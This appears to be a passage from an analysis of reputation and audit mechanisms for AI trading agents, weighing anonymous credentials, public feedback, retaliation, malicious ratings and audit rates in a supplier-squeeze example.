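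ACTA's privacy features could even help an agent keep separate reputations. When an agent presents a proof, it leaves a marker that stops it from using the same proof twice. Markers left with different partners have no visible connection, so the partners cannot discover that they dealt with the same agent. The proposal acknowledges that a malicious anonymous agent would face no accountability. It leaves open whether a group of trustees should be able to identify such an agent after proof of abuse, and who would choose them. The jam producer would want trustees to have this power, since its complaint is useless if nobody can connect it to the chain.

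### The costs of being seen

A public record also exposes honest business. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* gives the example of a trading service whose routing agent calls a risk-assessment agent fifty times a day and rates it publicly. From these ratings, competitors could work out which suppliers the service uses, how often it uses them and how satisfied it is, and then reconstruct its strategy. Sellers could also use published prices to detect one another's secret discounts, as cartels have done, and their software could respond to a discount within seconds. Publishing late payments and broken orders but keeping prices hidden would avoid much of this harm.

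ERC-8004 also publishes the account of whoever leaves feedback, which makes retaliation easy. Under the ACTA proposal, a client could instead prove that it had a genuine dealing and had not already rated it, without revealing its account. This hides one customer among thousands, but it does little for the jam producer if the chain buys jam from only three firms. The chain can guess who complained, and the details of the complaint may confirm the guess. Random audits protect such a supplier better, because the chain can't tell whether anyone complained.

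Malicious complaints are another problem. In AgentValve, negative feedback permanently uses up some of the trust that carried the payment, so a hostile buyer could try to destroy the links between honest agents. The buyer must first pay honest sellers and rate them well to gain a route to them. With paths of at most four links, it can destroy trust worth no more than three times what it has paid them, but the honest agents still bear that loss.

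A chain can also gain from publicity that makes it look tough. Suppose four of the chain's other twenty suppliers depend on it, and news of the squeeze frightens each of them into making a concession worth 10 to the chain instead of leaving. The news then costs the chain 16 × 9 − 40, or 104, instead of 180. The q needed to deter a single squeeze rises from 0.061 to 0.106. If 10% of victims report and 30% of reports succeed, the audit rate needed rises from 4% to almost 10%. An auditor could reduce the chain's advantage by requiring it to repay the producer and publishing the repayment along with the offence, so that the other dependent suppliers learn that a supplier who resists can get its money back.
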